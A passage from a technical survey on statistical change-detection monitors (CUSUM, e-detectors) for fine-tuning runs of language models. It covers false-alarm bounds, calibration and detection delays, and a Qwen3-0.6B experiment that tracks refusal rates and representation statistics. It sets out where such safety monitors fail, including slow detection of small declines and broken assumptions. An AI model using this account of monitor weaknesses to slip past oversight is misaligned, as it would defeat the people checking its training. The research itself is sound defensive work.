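The sum satisfies this condition for the following reason. Write Λⱼ for the fortune, at the moment of stopping, from the game that began at step j. Whether the monitor will still be running at step j is already settled before measurement j arrives, and from that point the game is worth at most $1 on average. So

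E[M_τ] = Σⱼ E[Λⱼ · 1(τ ≥ j)] ≤ Σⱼ P(τ ≥ j) = E[τ].

The maximum of several non-negative fortunes cannot exceed their sum, so e-CUSUM satisfies the condition too.

The guarantee on false alarms takes two more lines. Let T be the first time that M reaches 1/α. If a healthy run has any chance of never setting off the alarm, the expected value of T is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise M_T ≥ 1/α by the definition of T, and therefore

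E[T] ≥ E[M_T] ≥ 1/α.

The ARL is at least 1/α. The proof needs no simulation, no large-sample approximation and no assumption that the measurements are independent.

The bound is the best possible for e-SR. If a sceptic never bets, every fortune stays at $1, so the sum after n steps is n and e-SR sounds its alarm exactly at step 1/α. In the same case, the e-CUSUM statistic stays at 1 and never triggers the alarm, so its threshold could be much lower. A designer who knows the healthy distribution well enough to simulate it can find that lower threshold. For everyone else, Shin and colleagues recommend e-SR, which at the same threshold never sounds later than e-CUSUM.

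Even when the average time to a false alarm is long, some false alarms can come early. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors also limit these, which matters for the probability of a false alarm during a run. In the same paper, the guarantee can be defined by the number of measurements instead of elapsed time. If a provider evaluates only every fifth checkpoint to save money, the guarantee then applies to the expected number of evaluations before a false alarm.

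### What the guarantee requires of the measurements

The proof requires that, in a healthy run, the expected payoff Lₙ given everything seen so far is at most 1. Shin and colleagues show that this holds for measurements that are 0 or 1, as long as the failure rate pₙ never exceeds p₀, the limit used to design the bets. It holds even if pₙ drifts or depends on the past. In the running example, the failure rate can therefore vary from checkpoint to checkpoint, provided it stays at or below 2%.

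Reusing the same 50 prompts would violate the condition. Suppose the model always fails on 2% of the prompts in the pool. A fixed set of 50 has about an 8% chance of containing three or more of them. A set with three adds 0.83 to the evidence at every checkpoint, so CUSUM raises a false alarm at the ninth, although the model has not changed. With fresh prompts at each checkpoint, an unlucky draw does not affect the next one.

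*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a practical detector that falls outside the theory. The detector monitors a model as it writes an answer, to catch when the text begins to repeat itself. At each token it computes a score from 0 to 1, weighting repetition at 0.7 and sudden jumps in uncertainty at 0.3. It then bets that the score will exceed its healthy average. But the score depends on the recent text, so after some passages its expected value may be above that average even when nothing is wrong. The paper therefore calls the detector only "e-process-inspired" and measures its false-alarm rate by experiment. Whatever its name, a detector based on a model's activations or training loss could easily have the same problem.

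### When the degraded rate is unknown

The detector is designed for a specific degraded rate, but nobody knows in advance how badly a run will degrade. A wrong guess can make the alarm slow or useless, though it doesn't weaken the guarantee on false alarms, which depends only on the healthy rate. The table gives the average evidence per checkpoint for three versions of the detector, each designed for a different degraded rate.

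| Designed for | True rate 2% | True rate 5% | True rate 10% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.6 | +0.8 | +3.2 | +7.9 |
| 10% | −2.6 | 0.0 | +4.2 | +12.7 |
| 20% | −7.6 | −3.9 | +2.4 | +14.9 |

A detector designed for a 10% failure rate accumulates no evidence on average from a model that fails 5% of the time, so it may take very long to react. One designed for 20% would treat such a model as healthy. It is safer to design for too small a decline than too large a one, because a detector designed for 5% still accumulates three quarters of the available evidence when the true rate is 10%.

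To avoid choosing among the three versions of e-SR, the monitor can run a mixture, which sounds the alarm when the average of all three reaches 1/α. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so the average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector and the same guarantee holds. In the worst case, two versions contribute almost nothing and the third has to reach 3,000 instead of 1,000. This takes an extra ln 3 ≈ 1.1 of log evidence, or about a quarter of a checkpoint at a true rate of 10%. Using the largest of the three instead of the average would be invalid at the same threshold, because it amounts to choosing the bet after seeing the result.

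Another option is to estimate the degraded rate from earlier checkpoints and base the next bet on it. This plug-in method is also valid, as long as each bet uses only past data. Ramdas and colleagues warn against using the raw frequency as the estimate. If the model has not failed yet, that estimate is zero, so the sceptic bets everything on a refusal. The first failure then wipes out the sceptic's money in that game, with no way to recover. Slight smoothing of the estimate prevents this.

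Shin and colleagues tested mixtures in a simulation in which a success rate rose from 50% to 60%, with a target ARL of 500. The ideal CUSUM, which was given both rates and an exactly tuned threshold, had a worst-case average delay of 91 observations. For a traditional method that re-estimates the new rate at every step, the delay was 124. The e-SR mixture was given only a range for the new rate, 51% to 99%, and used the plain threshold of 500. Its worst-case delay was still shorter than the traditional method's, and it sometimes detected late changes faster than the ideal CUSUM.

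### When the measurements are scores

Many safety measurements are scores rather than simple failures or refusals. For example, a judge model might rate the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. The distribution of these ratings is unknown, so a detector can't compute a likelihood ratio, but it can still use a bet.

Let m be the highest average score that the designer accepts, and let X be the score of the next answer. Shin and colleagues use the payoff

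L = 1 + λ(X/m − 1),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. The payoff cannot be negative. If the expected score, given the past, is at most m, the expected payoff is at most 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. That is all the ARL proof needs.

With m = 0.02 and λ = 0.0816, the bet pays 0.918 for a score of 0 and 5 for a score of 1, as in the running example. It also handles partial harm, paying about 2.14 for a score of 0.3. The size of the bet, λ, needs some care because at λ = 0.5 every harmless answer would halve the sceptic's fortune, and only frequent or severe harm could make up for it. A mixture over several values of λ deals with this in the same way as a mixture over failure rates.

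A detector can have a nearly optimal delay even when little is known about the scores. In *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove a lower bound on the delay of any detector that guarantees a given ARL for every healthy distribution with a mean of at most m. They also construct a betting detector whose delay approaches this bound as the ARL grows. Their proof assumes independent measurements with one fixed distribution before the change and another after it, so the result is less applicable to a slow decline. The result also concerns very large ARLs, so it may not be a close guide for a run of 40 checkpoints.

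### When the healthy level is unknown too

Unlike the detectors above, conformal test martingales don't need a number for the healthy level, such as 2%. They compare each new value with all the earlier ones and record its rank as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the order of the values carries no information, these fractions are independent and uniformly distributed. The martingale tracks the winnings from betting that they are not, which grow during a sudden run of unusually high ranks. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses the method to decide when a prediction model no longer fits its data and needs retraining.

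Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that the standard versions can be very slow. If a detector is designed to limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm, its delay can grow in proportion to the length of the healthy period. If it is designed for a given ARL, the delay can grow with the square root of that ARL. They restart the bets at every time step, much as an e-detector is built from a sequential test, and the delay then grows only logarithmically. In one simulation, the restarted detector reacted about 350 times faster when the change came at the latest point they tried.

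This freedom is of limited use for monitoring a model's refusal rate during training, because the method also reacts to harmless changes and misses a run that was bad from the start. A change after only a few checkpoints is also hard to detect, because the degraded values soon outnumber the healthy ones they are compared with. The method looks more suitable for the training data. If the provider has shuffled the examples and scores them all with one fixed model, their order should carry no information, and a cluster of unusual examples would be a real anomaly.

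### Would a plain threshold do as well?

The obvious alternative to accumulating measurements is to sound the alarm whenever a single one is bad enough. Factories have used this rule, called the Shewhart chart, since before CUSUM existed. Its weakness is that it ignores all earlier measurements. Xie and colleagues note that it is still optimal in one sense, since it has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs.

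In the running example, suppose a plain threshold sounds the alarm at six or more failures out of 50. The ARL is then about 2,090 checkpoints, and a model that has degraded to a 10% failure rate sets off the alarm after 2.6 checkpoints on average. CUSUM is barely faster, because 50 prompts at one checkpoint already provide a lot of evidence. If the model degrades only to 5%, the plain threshold takes about 26 checkpoints, which is most of the run. A CUSUM designed for that rate, with an ARL at least as long, takes about 10. Accumulating evidence therefore helps most when the decline is small and persistent, as in the early stages of gradual erosion.

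The best experimental support for the plain threshold comes from monitoring a model's responses and conversations as they unfold, not its training. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used a second model, the verifier, to score the text after each step. Their monitor raised an alarm the first time the score fell below a fixed threshold, which they chose from labelled examples to limit the share of safe responses flagged. They compared this monitor with the e-valuator, which estimates a likelihood ratio for the whole history of scores and treats it as an e-process.

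They tested both methods on step-by-step answers to maths problems, on conversations in which human testers tried to provoke harmful replies, and on a set of harmful and harmless single responses. Neither method consistently caught more failures. The e-valuator with a calibrated threshold caught the most in the testers' conversations, and the plain threshold caught the most among the single responses. The plain threshold consistently raised the alarm earlier, flagging wrong maths answers about halfway through. For one model, the e-valuator with the theoretical threshold of 1/α exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate at the two strictest settings. Its likelihood ratios were estimates, so the theory behind 1/α no longer strictly applied.

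These results transfer only partly to fine-tuning. Each verifier score was based on the entire text up to that step, so it already combined much of the evidence from earlier steps. In fine-tuning, the failure count at a checkpoint reflects only that checkpoint, so a detector can add more by accumulating evidence across checkpoints.

Calibration is also much more expensive in training. For responses, one calibration example is one labelled response. For fine-tuning it is an entire healthy run, similar to the runs that the monitor will later face. The simpler of the two calibration rules that Schirmer and colleagues use requires

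(n/(n + 1)) · R̂ + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of safe calibration examples, R̂ the share of them that the threshold flags and ε the permitted false-alarm rate. Even if the threshold flags none of them, a rate of 5% takes at least 19 healthy runs and a rate of 1% takes 99.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tested alarms calibrated on only two healthy runs. The alarms monitored real training runs of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, using a measure of how many dimensions the model's internal representations use. Each of three healthy runs served once as the test run, with the other two used for calibration. The alarms detected every kind of damage the researchers introduced, such as duplicated data or too high a learning rate, within 60 steps, but they also sounded in all three healthy test runs. A revised version, which the researchers designed after seeing the results, still gave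 false alarms in two of the three. With n = 2, the formula could not guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in three.

Calibration can also set the threshold for accumulated evidence. The calibrated version of the e-valuator bases its threshold on the highest values that the accumulated evidence reaches on safe examples. A provider with a few dozen comparable healthy runs could similarly set a CUSUM threshold from the peak CUSUM value in each run. This threshold would probably be lower than ln(1/α), so the alarm would be faster. For a new model or an unusual kind of training, there may be no comparable runs, and the provider would have to use ln(1/α), which doesn't require them.

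## What a false-alarm guarantee promises, and a test of one

Someone deciding whether to trust an alarm usually wants to know the run-level false-alarm probability, which is the share of healthy runs in which the alarm sounds at least once. The ARL alone does not determine this probability, even when it is much longer than the run, as with an ARL of 1,000 checkpoints for a run of 40.

### From the average wait to the single run

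Suppose false alarms arrive at a constant rate, so that a detector that has been silent for 30 checkpoints is just as likely to sound at the next one as it was at the start. The chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy run of m checkpoints is then approximately

1 − e^(−m/ARL).

With an ARL of 40 checkpoints, about 63% of healthy 40-checkpoint runs would set off the alarm. Half of all false alarms come within the first 28 checkpoints, but a few very long waits raise the average to 40. With an ARL of 1,000, the share of healthy 40-checkpoint runs that set off the alarm falls to 3.9%. Reducing it to 1% requires an ARL of nearly 4,000.

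The constant rate is a good approximation for many detectors with high thresholds. Pollak and Tartakovsky proved in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* that, for a broad class of detectors, the time to a false alarm approaches an exponential distribution, which is what a constant rate produces.

The definition of the ARL does not require the false-alarm rate to be constant, however. Ramdas gives a contrived example in which a detector tosses a coin to decide whether to sound a false alarm at step 1 or step 7. Its ARL is 4, although half of its false alarms come at the first step. Changing the 7 to 1,999 raises the ARL to 1,000, but the detector would still flag half of all healthy 40-checkpoint runs, because the late alarms that raise the average come long after those runs end.

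Ramdas also analyses a milder version of this that can be useful. The detector accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm at the first measurement and then switches to a stricter threshold, for an ARL of exactly 100. If the measurements are normally distributed and have shifted by one standard deviation from the first measurement onward, it has a 39% chance of detecting the shift immediately. For any e-detector with a threshold of 100, that chance is at most 9%. The worst-case delay is slightly longer, at 11.5 measurements instead of 10.8. A provider who mainly fears datasets that are bad from the first batch might prefer this detector, but could not tell from the ARL of 100 that one healthy run in ten sets off the alarm immediately.

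### The m/A bound

An e-detector cannot concentrate its false alarms at the start in this way. Let M be its statistic, A the threshold and T the alarm time, and stop the run at T or at checkpoint m, whichever comes first. Call that moment ρ. If the alarm has sounded by then, M is at least A, and otherwise it is at least 0. In a healthy run, therefore,

A · P(T ≤ m) ≤ E[M_ρ] ≤ E[ρ] ≤ m,

and dividing by A gives

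P(T ≤ m) ≤ m/A.

The middle inequality is the defining property of an e-detector. Ramdas proves the same bound for runs whose length depends on the data, with the expected length in place of m. This covers a provider who ends each run when the loss stops improving. Saha and Ramdas prove the fixed-length bound for their own detectors, which test for any change.

In the running example, with 40 checkpoints and a healthy failure rate of at most 2%, a threshold of A = 1,000 limits false alarms to 4% of healthy runs. A 5% limit needs A = 800, and a 1% limit needs A = 4,000. Three checkpoints after the change in the previous section's worked run, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic was 3,030, so the 1% limit would have delayed that alarm by at least one checkpoint.

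The value of m depends on how often the detector opens a new game. The detectors in the running example open one per checkpoint. If they opened one per prompt, a run would contain 2,000 games, and a 1% limit would require A = 200,000.

The bound can be very conservative. If the healthy failure rate is exactly 2% at every checkpoint, the CUSUM with its threshold at ln 1,000 flags about 0.5% of healthy runs, well below the 4% bound. Its actual ARL is about 8,500 checkpoints. A provider who was certain that the rate was 2% could therefore use a much lower threshold.

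The m/A bound does not imply the ARL guarantee either. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, points out that if the first false alarm were equally likely to come at any step from 1 to A, the bound would hold but the ARL would be only about A/2. E-detectors satisfy both conditions, so a provider who uses one can quote whichever guarantee suits the question.

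### A lower threshold for harm present from the start

*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) distinguishes three guarantees for a monitor: a minimum average run length (ARL), a maximum probability of a false alarm by some fixed time, and a maximum probability of ever giving a false alarm. The third is the strongest, and a sequential test that starts at step 0 can provide it. To limit that probability to 1%, the test uses a threshold of 1/0.01 = 100, however long the run.

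The change detector needs a threshold of 4,000 for the same 1% guarantee because it in effect runs 40 tests, one starting at each checkpoint. Song warns that the guarantee for a single e-process does not carry over to an unadjusted sum or maximum of restarted ones. A provider who used a change detector with the threshold of 100 would make that mistake, and the m/A bound would then guarantee only that at most 40% of healthy runs set off the alarm.

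The provider can divide the false-alarm budget unequally among the starting points. Saha and Ramdas give each one a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and sound the alarm when the weighted sum of the fortunes reaches 1/α. Equal weights of 1/40 reproduce the threshold of 4,000. Shuffled bad data appears from the first batch, so a provider might instead put half the weight on the first starting point and divide the rest equally among the other 39. The game that starts at the first checkpoint would then set off the alarm by itself at a fortune of 200, and any later game would do so at 7,800. The total risk is still 1%. Compared with equal weights, the threshold for the later games rises by only 0.67 on the log scale, about a sixth of what an average checkpoint adds once the model has degraded to a 10% failure rate.

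### Where training breaks the assumptions

All these limits depend on an accurate description of a healthy run. Suppose the healthy failure rate in the running example is 3% instead of the assumed 2%. The CUSUM that would have flagged 0.5% of healthy runs now flags about 10%, and its ARL drops from about 8,500 checkpoints to about 370. This mistake is easy to make because an estimate from 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, so a measured 2% is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

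*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) shows the same sensitivity in a CUSUM designed for an ARL of 100. When the baseline was estimated from past observations, the actual ARL varied substantially between samples, even with 1,000 observations. Adjusting the threshold so that the ARL averages 100 across samples makes short ARLs more common, because a few very long ones pull up the average. Gandy and Kvaløy instead resample the past data to estimate the error in the baseline, and raise the threshold until the ARL is at least 100 with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For an e-detector, the equivalent precaution is to design the bets for the upper end of the plausible range of healthy rates.

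Raising the threshold does little to prevent false alarms caused by reusing probe prompts. For the unlucky set in the previous section, with three prompts that a healthy model always fails, a threshold of 4,000 only delays the false alarm from the ninth checkpoint to the eleventh. If the provider uses the same set for every run, an unlucky choice flags nearly every healthy run.

Successive checkpoints also resemble one another, since each inherits most of its weights from the last. An e-detector can tolerate this as long as the failure rate stays within its limit, but calibration by shuffling cannot. Song simulated sequences of 120 measurements with no change-point, in which half of each deviation carried over to the next measurement, and set the threshold by shuffling the values within each sequence. The test should have flagged 5% of the sequences, but it flagged 488 out of 1,000. An alternative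 is to shuffle blocks of consecutive measurements, and for fine-tuning the natural block is a whole run. In Song's simulations, blocks of 20 brought the false-alarm rate down to 4.5%, but the test then found a real shift only 22% of the time, compared with 70% for blocks of five.

Healthy runs also drift, and a medical example shows how this can raise the false-alarm rate. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) describes a detector that monitors blood potassium after a heart attack. Its ARL was about 180 measurements, so the constant-rate formula predicts a false alarm within the first 60 measurements for 28% of patients whose potassium never changes. The alarm actually sounded for 39% of patients who survived. A much higher threshold cut the predicted share to 5%, but the actual share was still 23%. The study concludes that potassium changes in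 survivors too, though less than in patients who die. Raising the threshold quickly eliminates alarms caused by chance, but it is much less effective against alarms caused by real changes that turn out to be harmless, which are common in fine-tuning.

The last difficulty is variation between random seeds. Two healthy runs on the same data can settle at slightly different levels and stay there. A baseline averaged over several runs is then slightly off for each run, in the same direction at every checkpoint. A detector designed to accumulate small persistent differences will accumulate this error too.

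### Several statistics at once

A provider may want to watch refusals, the loss and several internal quantities together, and raise the alarm when any of them looks wrong. Each additional statistic is another chance of a false alarm. If J tests have alarm times T₁, …, T_J, the combined alarm time T is the earliest of them. The combined alarm sounds by checkpoint m only if at least one test has sounded by then, and the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities:

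P(T ≤ m) ≤ P(T₁ ≤ m) + … + P(T_J ≤ m).

This is the union bound. To keep the total at α, the provider can allow each of the J tests α/J. The tests need not be independent. If two of them tend to raise alarms in the same healthy runs, the sum counts those runs twice and overstates the probability of a false alarm. Monitoring five statistics for both rises and falls requires ten tests, so a 1% limit leaves 0.1% for each. In the running example, this raises the threshold for each test from 4,000 to 40,000.

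With e-detectors, it is better to average the ten statistics and sound the alarm when the average reaches 4,000. As with the mixtures in the previous section, the average is an e-detector, so the m/A bound applies. If any one of the ten reaches 40,000, the average must be at least 4,000, so this alarm never comes later than the one based on the union bound, and it comes earlier when several statistics rise together. Averaging is unsafe for detectors that control only their ARL. Ramdas averages two opposite coin-toss detectors and gets one that always reaches 2 at step 1, so its ARL at that threshold is 1 when it should be at least 2.

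### A test on real training runs

Most evidence about false alarms during training comes from simulations or from alarms tested on the same runs that calibrated them. Zhaohui Geoffrey Wang avoided both in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, the study with two calibration runs mentioned in the previous section. Wang tested whether CUSUMs on statistics of Qwen3-0.6B's internal representations could warn of damage before the loss on held-out text did.

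For each of three random seeds, Wang trained the model normally for 300 steps on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, then started four branches of 600 steps each from that checkpoint. One continued as before. Another used 15 times the normal learning rate, a third repeated the same eight examples, and a fourth switched to school maths problems at eight times the normal learning rate. Because the branches share their first 300 steps, the three damaged branches each have a real change-point at a known step, which runs with different settings from the start would not have.

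Every ten steps, Wang passed the same 256 held-out Dolly texts through the model and collected the final-layer representation of each token, a vector of 1,024 numbers. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of these vectors along their principal directions and qᵢ is the share of the total in direction i, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ).

It equals r when the variance is spread evenly over r directions, and falls towards 1 when a single direction dominates. The version of RankMe that Wang used for the alarm applies the same formula to the square roots of the variances, which reduces the influence of the largest variances. The other three statistics were the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variance, a measure of how unequal the variances are, and the average similarity between token vectors.

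Wang ran ten CUSUMs, one for rises and one for falls in each statistic. Wang standardised the measurements with the mean and standard deviation of two healthy branches, subtracted a slack of 0.5 and set each threshold just high enough that neither branch crossed it. The third seed supplied the healthy and damaged test runs, and each seed took a turn in this role. Wang fixed the procedure before looking at any damaged branch. The comparison was a simple alarm that sounded when the held-out loss rose three standard deviations above its healthy mean.

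| Branch | First alarm from the ten CUSUMs (steps after the split) | Alarm on held-out loss | Lead of the CUSUMs, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | 10–20 | 10 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Eight examples repeated | 20–30 | 20–30 | +10, −10, 0 |
| Switch to maths problems | 20–60 | 10 | −10, −20, −50 |
| Healthy | 60, 460 and 450 (all false) | none | – |

The CUSUMs flagged every healthy branch, while the loss alarm flagged none. The CUSUMs were also faster than the loss alarm in only one of nine cases, by a single measurement, and slower in six. The loss alarm had the advantage of almost noiseless measurements, because each was an average over some 31,000 tokens.

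Variation between seeds explains much of the trouble. One seed had a RankMe of 814.2, while the other two had 812.9 and 813.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the first seed was about 2.4 standard deviations above the baseline from the other two. After subtracting the slack, a CUSUM would add about 1.9 at each measurement and reach 11 after six. The thresholds ranged from 12 to 20, and that seed's false alarm came at the sixth measurement, from the CUSUM for increases in RankMe.

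The revised version mentioned earlier subtracts each branch's own value at the split, which removes a constant offset. With this change, the first seed no longer set off a false alarm, but the other two still did, at steps 140 and 240. The CUSUMs also no longer beat the loss alarm in any of the nine cases.

Three false alarms out of three is less surprising than it looks. Each threshold was roughly the highest value in two healthy branches, so a third branch sets off the alarm if it is the most extreme of the three on any of the ten tests. Each of the three branches can easily be the most extreme on at least one test. In Wang's simulation with 12 independent statistics and two calibration runs, thresholds with no false alarms in calibration flagged 98.5% of new healthy runs.

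### Why rank rose under damage

The ten tests included rises because damage can increase the effective rank. In separate runs of 1,000 steps, repeating eight examples left the held-out loss 75% higher than in healthy runs, and the effective rank rose from 175 to 329. Falling rank is the usual warning sign in research on image models, where damaged representations typically collapse into fewer directions. An alarm based only on falling rank would have rated the worst model as the healthiest.

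The variances give a partial explanation. Under this damage the total variance grew from 650 to 820, while the variance along the largest direction fell from 85 to 75. Its share dropped from 13% to 9%, and the rest spread over many smaller directions. Rank statistics measure how evenly a model uses its directions, not how well. Wang does not establish why overfitting spreads the variance. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) may offer a clue. It found that representations expand in a phase of pretraining when models memorise short word sequences, and again during supervised fine-tuning. Repeating eight examples many times could be an extreme case of the same process, though neither study tests this.

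The direction in which RankMe moves also depends on the kind of damage and on how RankMe is calculated. With too high a learning rate, RankMe fell in all three seeds when Wang first subtracted the average vector from the data, but rose in two of the three without that subtraction. Repeated data raised RankMe, while the other two kinds of damage usually lowered it at first, so the direction did help to identify the problem, which could be useful to an engineer who already knows that something has gone wrong.

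What counts as damage also depends on the purpose of the run. In the maths branch, loss on new maths problems improved from 1.40 to 1.10, while loss on Dolly worsened from 2.58 to 2.98. A customer who wanted a maths model might have considered the run a success.

How far the results apply to safety is uncertain. Wang tested one small model with three seeds, and all the damage began abruptly. The experiment measured damage by the loss on ordinary text and included no harmful data or requests. A model can stop refusing harmful requests while predicting ordinary text as well as before, so the held-out loss may be a much worse alarm for safety than it was in this experiment. The false-alarm results are more likely to apply, since they came from healthy runs and did not depend on the kind of damage.

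### How many healthy runs a claim needs

With two calibration runs, the observed false-alarm rate of a test can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. To limit the combined rate to 5%, Wang's ten tests would each have needed a rate of at most 0.5%, which two runs cannot confirm.

Suppose a provider records the highest value that a detector reaches in each of n healthy runs and uses the largest of these peaks as the threshold. If the next healthy run is of the same kind, its peak is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it is the highest is 1/(n + 1). This is why a 5% claim needs 19 runs and a 1% claim needs 99. These percentages are averages over all the calibration sets that the provider might have drawn. If the peaks in a particular set happen to be unusually low, the threshold will be too low, and every later healthy run that uses it will have a higher chance of a false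 alarm than claimed.

For the threshold actually in use, the probability that its true false-alarm rate exceeds p is (1 − p)ⁿ, because this happens only if all n peaks fall below the level that a healthy run exceeds with probability p. With 19 runs and p = 5%, it is 38%. To bring it down to 5%, n must satisfy

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Claimed limit on false alarms | Runs needed for the limit to hold on average | Runs needed for 95% confidence in the threshold | Same confidence, if one calibration run sets off the alarm |
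|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of healthy runs | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% of healthy runs | 99 | 299 | 473 |

The last column applies if the provider lowers the threshold to the second-highest peak, perhaps because one healthy run was unusual. Choosing between the two thresholds after seeing the results would weaken the claim.

Calibrating ten tests separately under the union bound takes far more healthy runs than calibrating them together. For a combined false-alarm limit of 5%, each test is allowed only 0.5%, which takes 199 runs even if the guarantee only has to hold on average. To calibrate the tests together, the provider can put the ten statistics on a common scale fixed in advance, record the highest value that any of them reaches in each healthy run, and apply the table to those peaks. The number of runs needed then doesn't depend on the number of statistics, although adding useless ones still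 raises the threshold and slows the alarm.

Doing 299 runs would be practical for a model as small as Wang's. Each 600-step branch took 9 to 13 minutes on one graphics card, so the branches would take a little over two days. For a large model, that many runs could require too much computation. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) comes closer to the necessary scale, with 200 healthy and 100 failed training runs. That would be enough to support a 5% false-alarm claim, but its threshold allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs. Even with that many false alarms allowed, an alarm on sudden spikes in the loss caught only 17% of the failures. It saved an average of 4% of a failed run's computing budget, while stopping at every false alarm would have wasted an average of 12% of a healthy run's. Across all 300 runs, the alarm would have wasted about six times as much computation as it saved.

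More runs help only if they resemble the runs the alarm will monitor. Repeating one dataset with 299 seeds supports a claim about that dataset only, and the next customer will bring a different one. The claim may not carry over to a new model either, since Cao and colleagues found that the same data can affect different models very differently. A statement of the guarantee must therefore include its conditions. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) recommends the same for factories, where a claim should name the detector, the amount of calibration data, the target and the probability of meeting it.

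A refusal monitor that uses fresh prompts at every checkpoint can avoid this by setting its threshold from the m/A bound, once its designer has decided which failure rate is acceptable. This doesn't work for spectral statistics, because nobody can say in advance which effective rank is safe.

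## Detection delay

Detection delay is the time between the change and the alarm. It varies with chance, so designers usually quote an average, which depends on when the change comes. A CUSUM with a threshold of 4,000 raises an alarm when its statistic, on a log scale, reaches ln 4,000 = 8.29. If a few unlucky prompts have already pushed the statistic to 4 when the model degrades, it has about half as far to rise as it would from zero. Since nobody knows in advance when the change will come, the theory uses the change time that gives the longest average delay.

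### Worst-case delay

There are two standard definitions of the worst case. Let ν be the last healthy measurement and T the alarm time. Lorden's definition is

sup_ν ess sup E_ν[(T − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, X_ν].

E_ν is the average over runs that change after measurement ν, and the superscript plus counts a false alarm before the change as a delay of zero. The "ess sup" picks the healthy measurements that leave the detector in the worst position, and the outer "sup" picks the worst change-point. Pollak found this too pessimistic. His version averages over the healthy measurements, using only runs that reach the change without a false alarm:

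sup_ν E_ν[T − ν | T > ν].

Pollak's delay is never longer than Lorden's. Veeravalli and Banerjee report an interpretation by Moustakides in which an adversary chooses when the change happens. The result is Lorden's delay if the adversary can see the measurements, and Pollak's if the adversary knows only how well the detector performs in general. A customer who fixes the dataset before the run starts is closer to Pollak's adversary.

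The two definitions give the same worst-case delay for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. Both statistics start at zero, their lowest possible value, so the expected delay is longest when the change occurs at the start. A designer can therefore measure the worst case by simulating a model that is degraded from the first checkpoint.

### The first-order law

When false alarms are rare, the worst-case delay of a well-designed detector is approximately

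delay ≈ ln(ARL) / KL divergence.

The average detection delay is roughly ln(ARL)/KL measurements. The numerator is the evidence required for an alarm, and setting this threshold to ln(ARL) guarantees the required average run length (ARL). The denominator is the average evidence in each measurement after the change. By Wald's identity, the average total evidence at the alarm is KL times the average number of measurements. That total is roughly the threshold, so dividing the threshold by KL gives the delay.

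No detector with a given ARL can have a delay much shorter than ln(ARL)/KL. Suppose one reliably raised an alarm after L degraded measurements, with L well below that. The evidence at that point would be about L × KL. Healthy models produce data that look this bad with probability roughly e^(−L × KL), which is much more than 1/ARL, so the detector would give false alarms too often. Xie and colleagues recount that Lai turned this argument into a proof for Pollak's delay, and therefore for Lorden's too.

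CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's worst-case standard for delay, provided that the threshold is tuned to the exact ARL. Under Pollak's standard, it is optimal only in the limit of rare false alarms. Lai extended the limiting result to dependent measurements, provided that the average evidence per measurement converges to a constant, which then replaces the KL divergence. Measurements from a steadily changing model may never meet that condition.

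In the running example, a healthy model fails on 2% of harmful prompts, and each checkpoint is tested on 50 harmful prompts. The table applies the law with the threshold of 4,000. Evidence is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Failure rate after the change | Evidence per prompt (nats) | Prompts to detection | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0022 | 3,740 | 75 |
| 4% | 0.0079 | 1,050 | 21 |
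| 5% | 0.016 | 510 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.084 | 100 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 28 | under 1 |

A rise to 10% takes two checkpoints to detect, and a rise to 4% takes 21, which is half the run. For small changes, the evidence from each checkpoint is roughly proportional to the square of the rise, so halving the rise makes detection take almost four times as long. A rise to 3% would take nearly two full runs to detect.

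The false-alarm rate has a much weaker effect on detection delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises the threshold by ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, which delays detection by about 27 prompts for a rise to 10% and 290 prompts for a rise to 4%.

### What the law leaves out

The law ignores overshoot, the amount by which the evidence exceeds the threshold when the alarm sounds. Evidence arrives in batches of 50 prompts, and the last batch usually pushes the total well past the threshold of 8.29. For a rise to 10%, the CUSUM's actual average delay is about 2.7 checkpoints, while the law gives 2. For a rise to 4%, each batch adds little evidence compared with the threshold, so the law's figure of 21 checkpoints is about right.

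The average delay also gives little information about the runs where detection is slowest. After a rise to 10%, the alarm sounds by the second checkpoint in 55% of runs, by the fourth in 92% and by the fifth in 97%. For finite runs, *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) proposes reporting the latency, which is the delay that a detector exceeds with at most a chosen small probability. With that probability set at 5%, the latency here is five checkpoints. If the rise is only to 4% and begins halfway through the run, the alarm has only about an even chance of sounding before the run ends.

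Huang and Veeravalli prove that the latency of any detector grows at least in proportion to

ln(run length) + ln(1/false-alarm probability).

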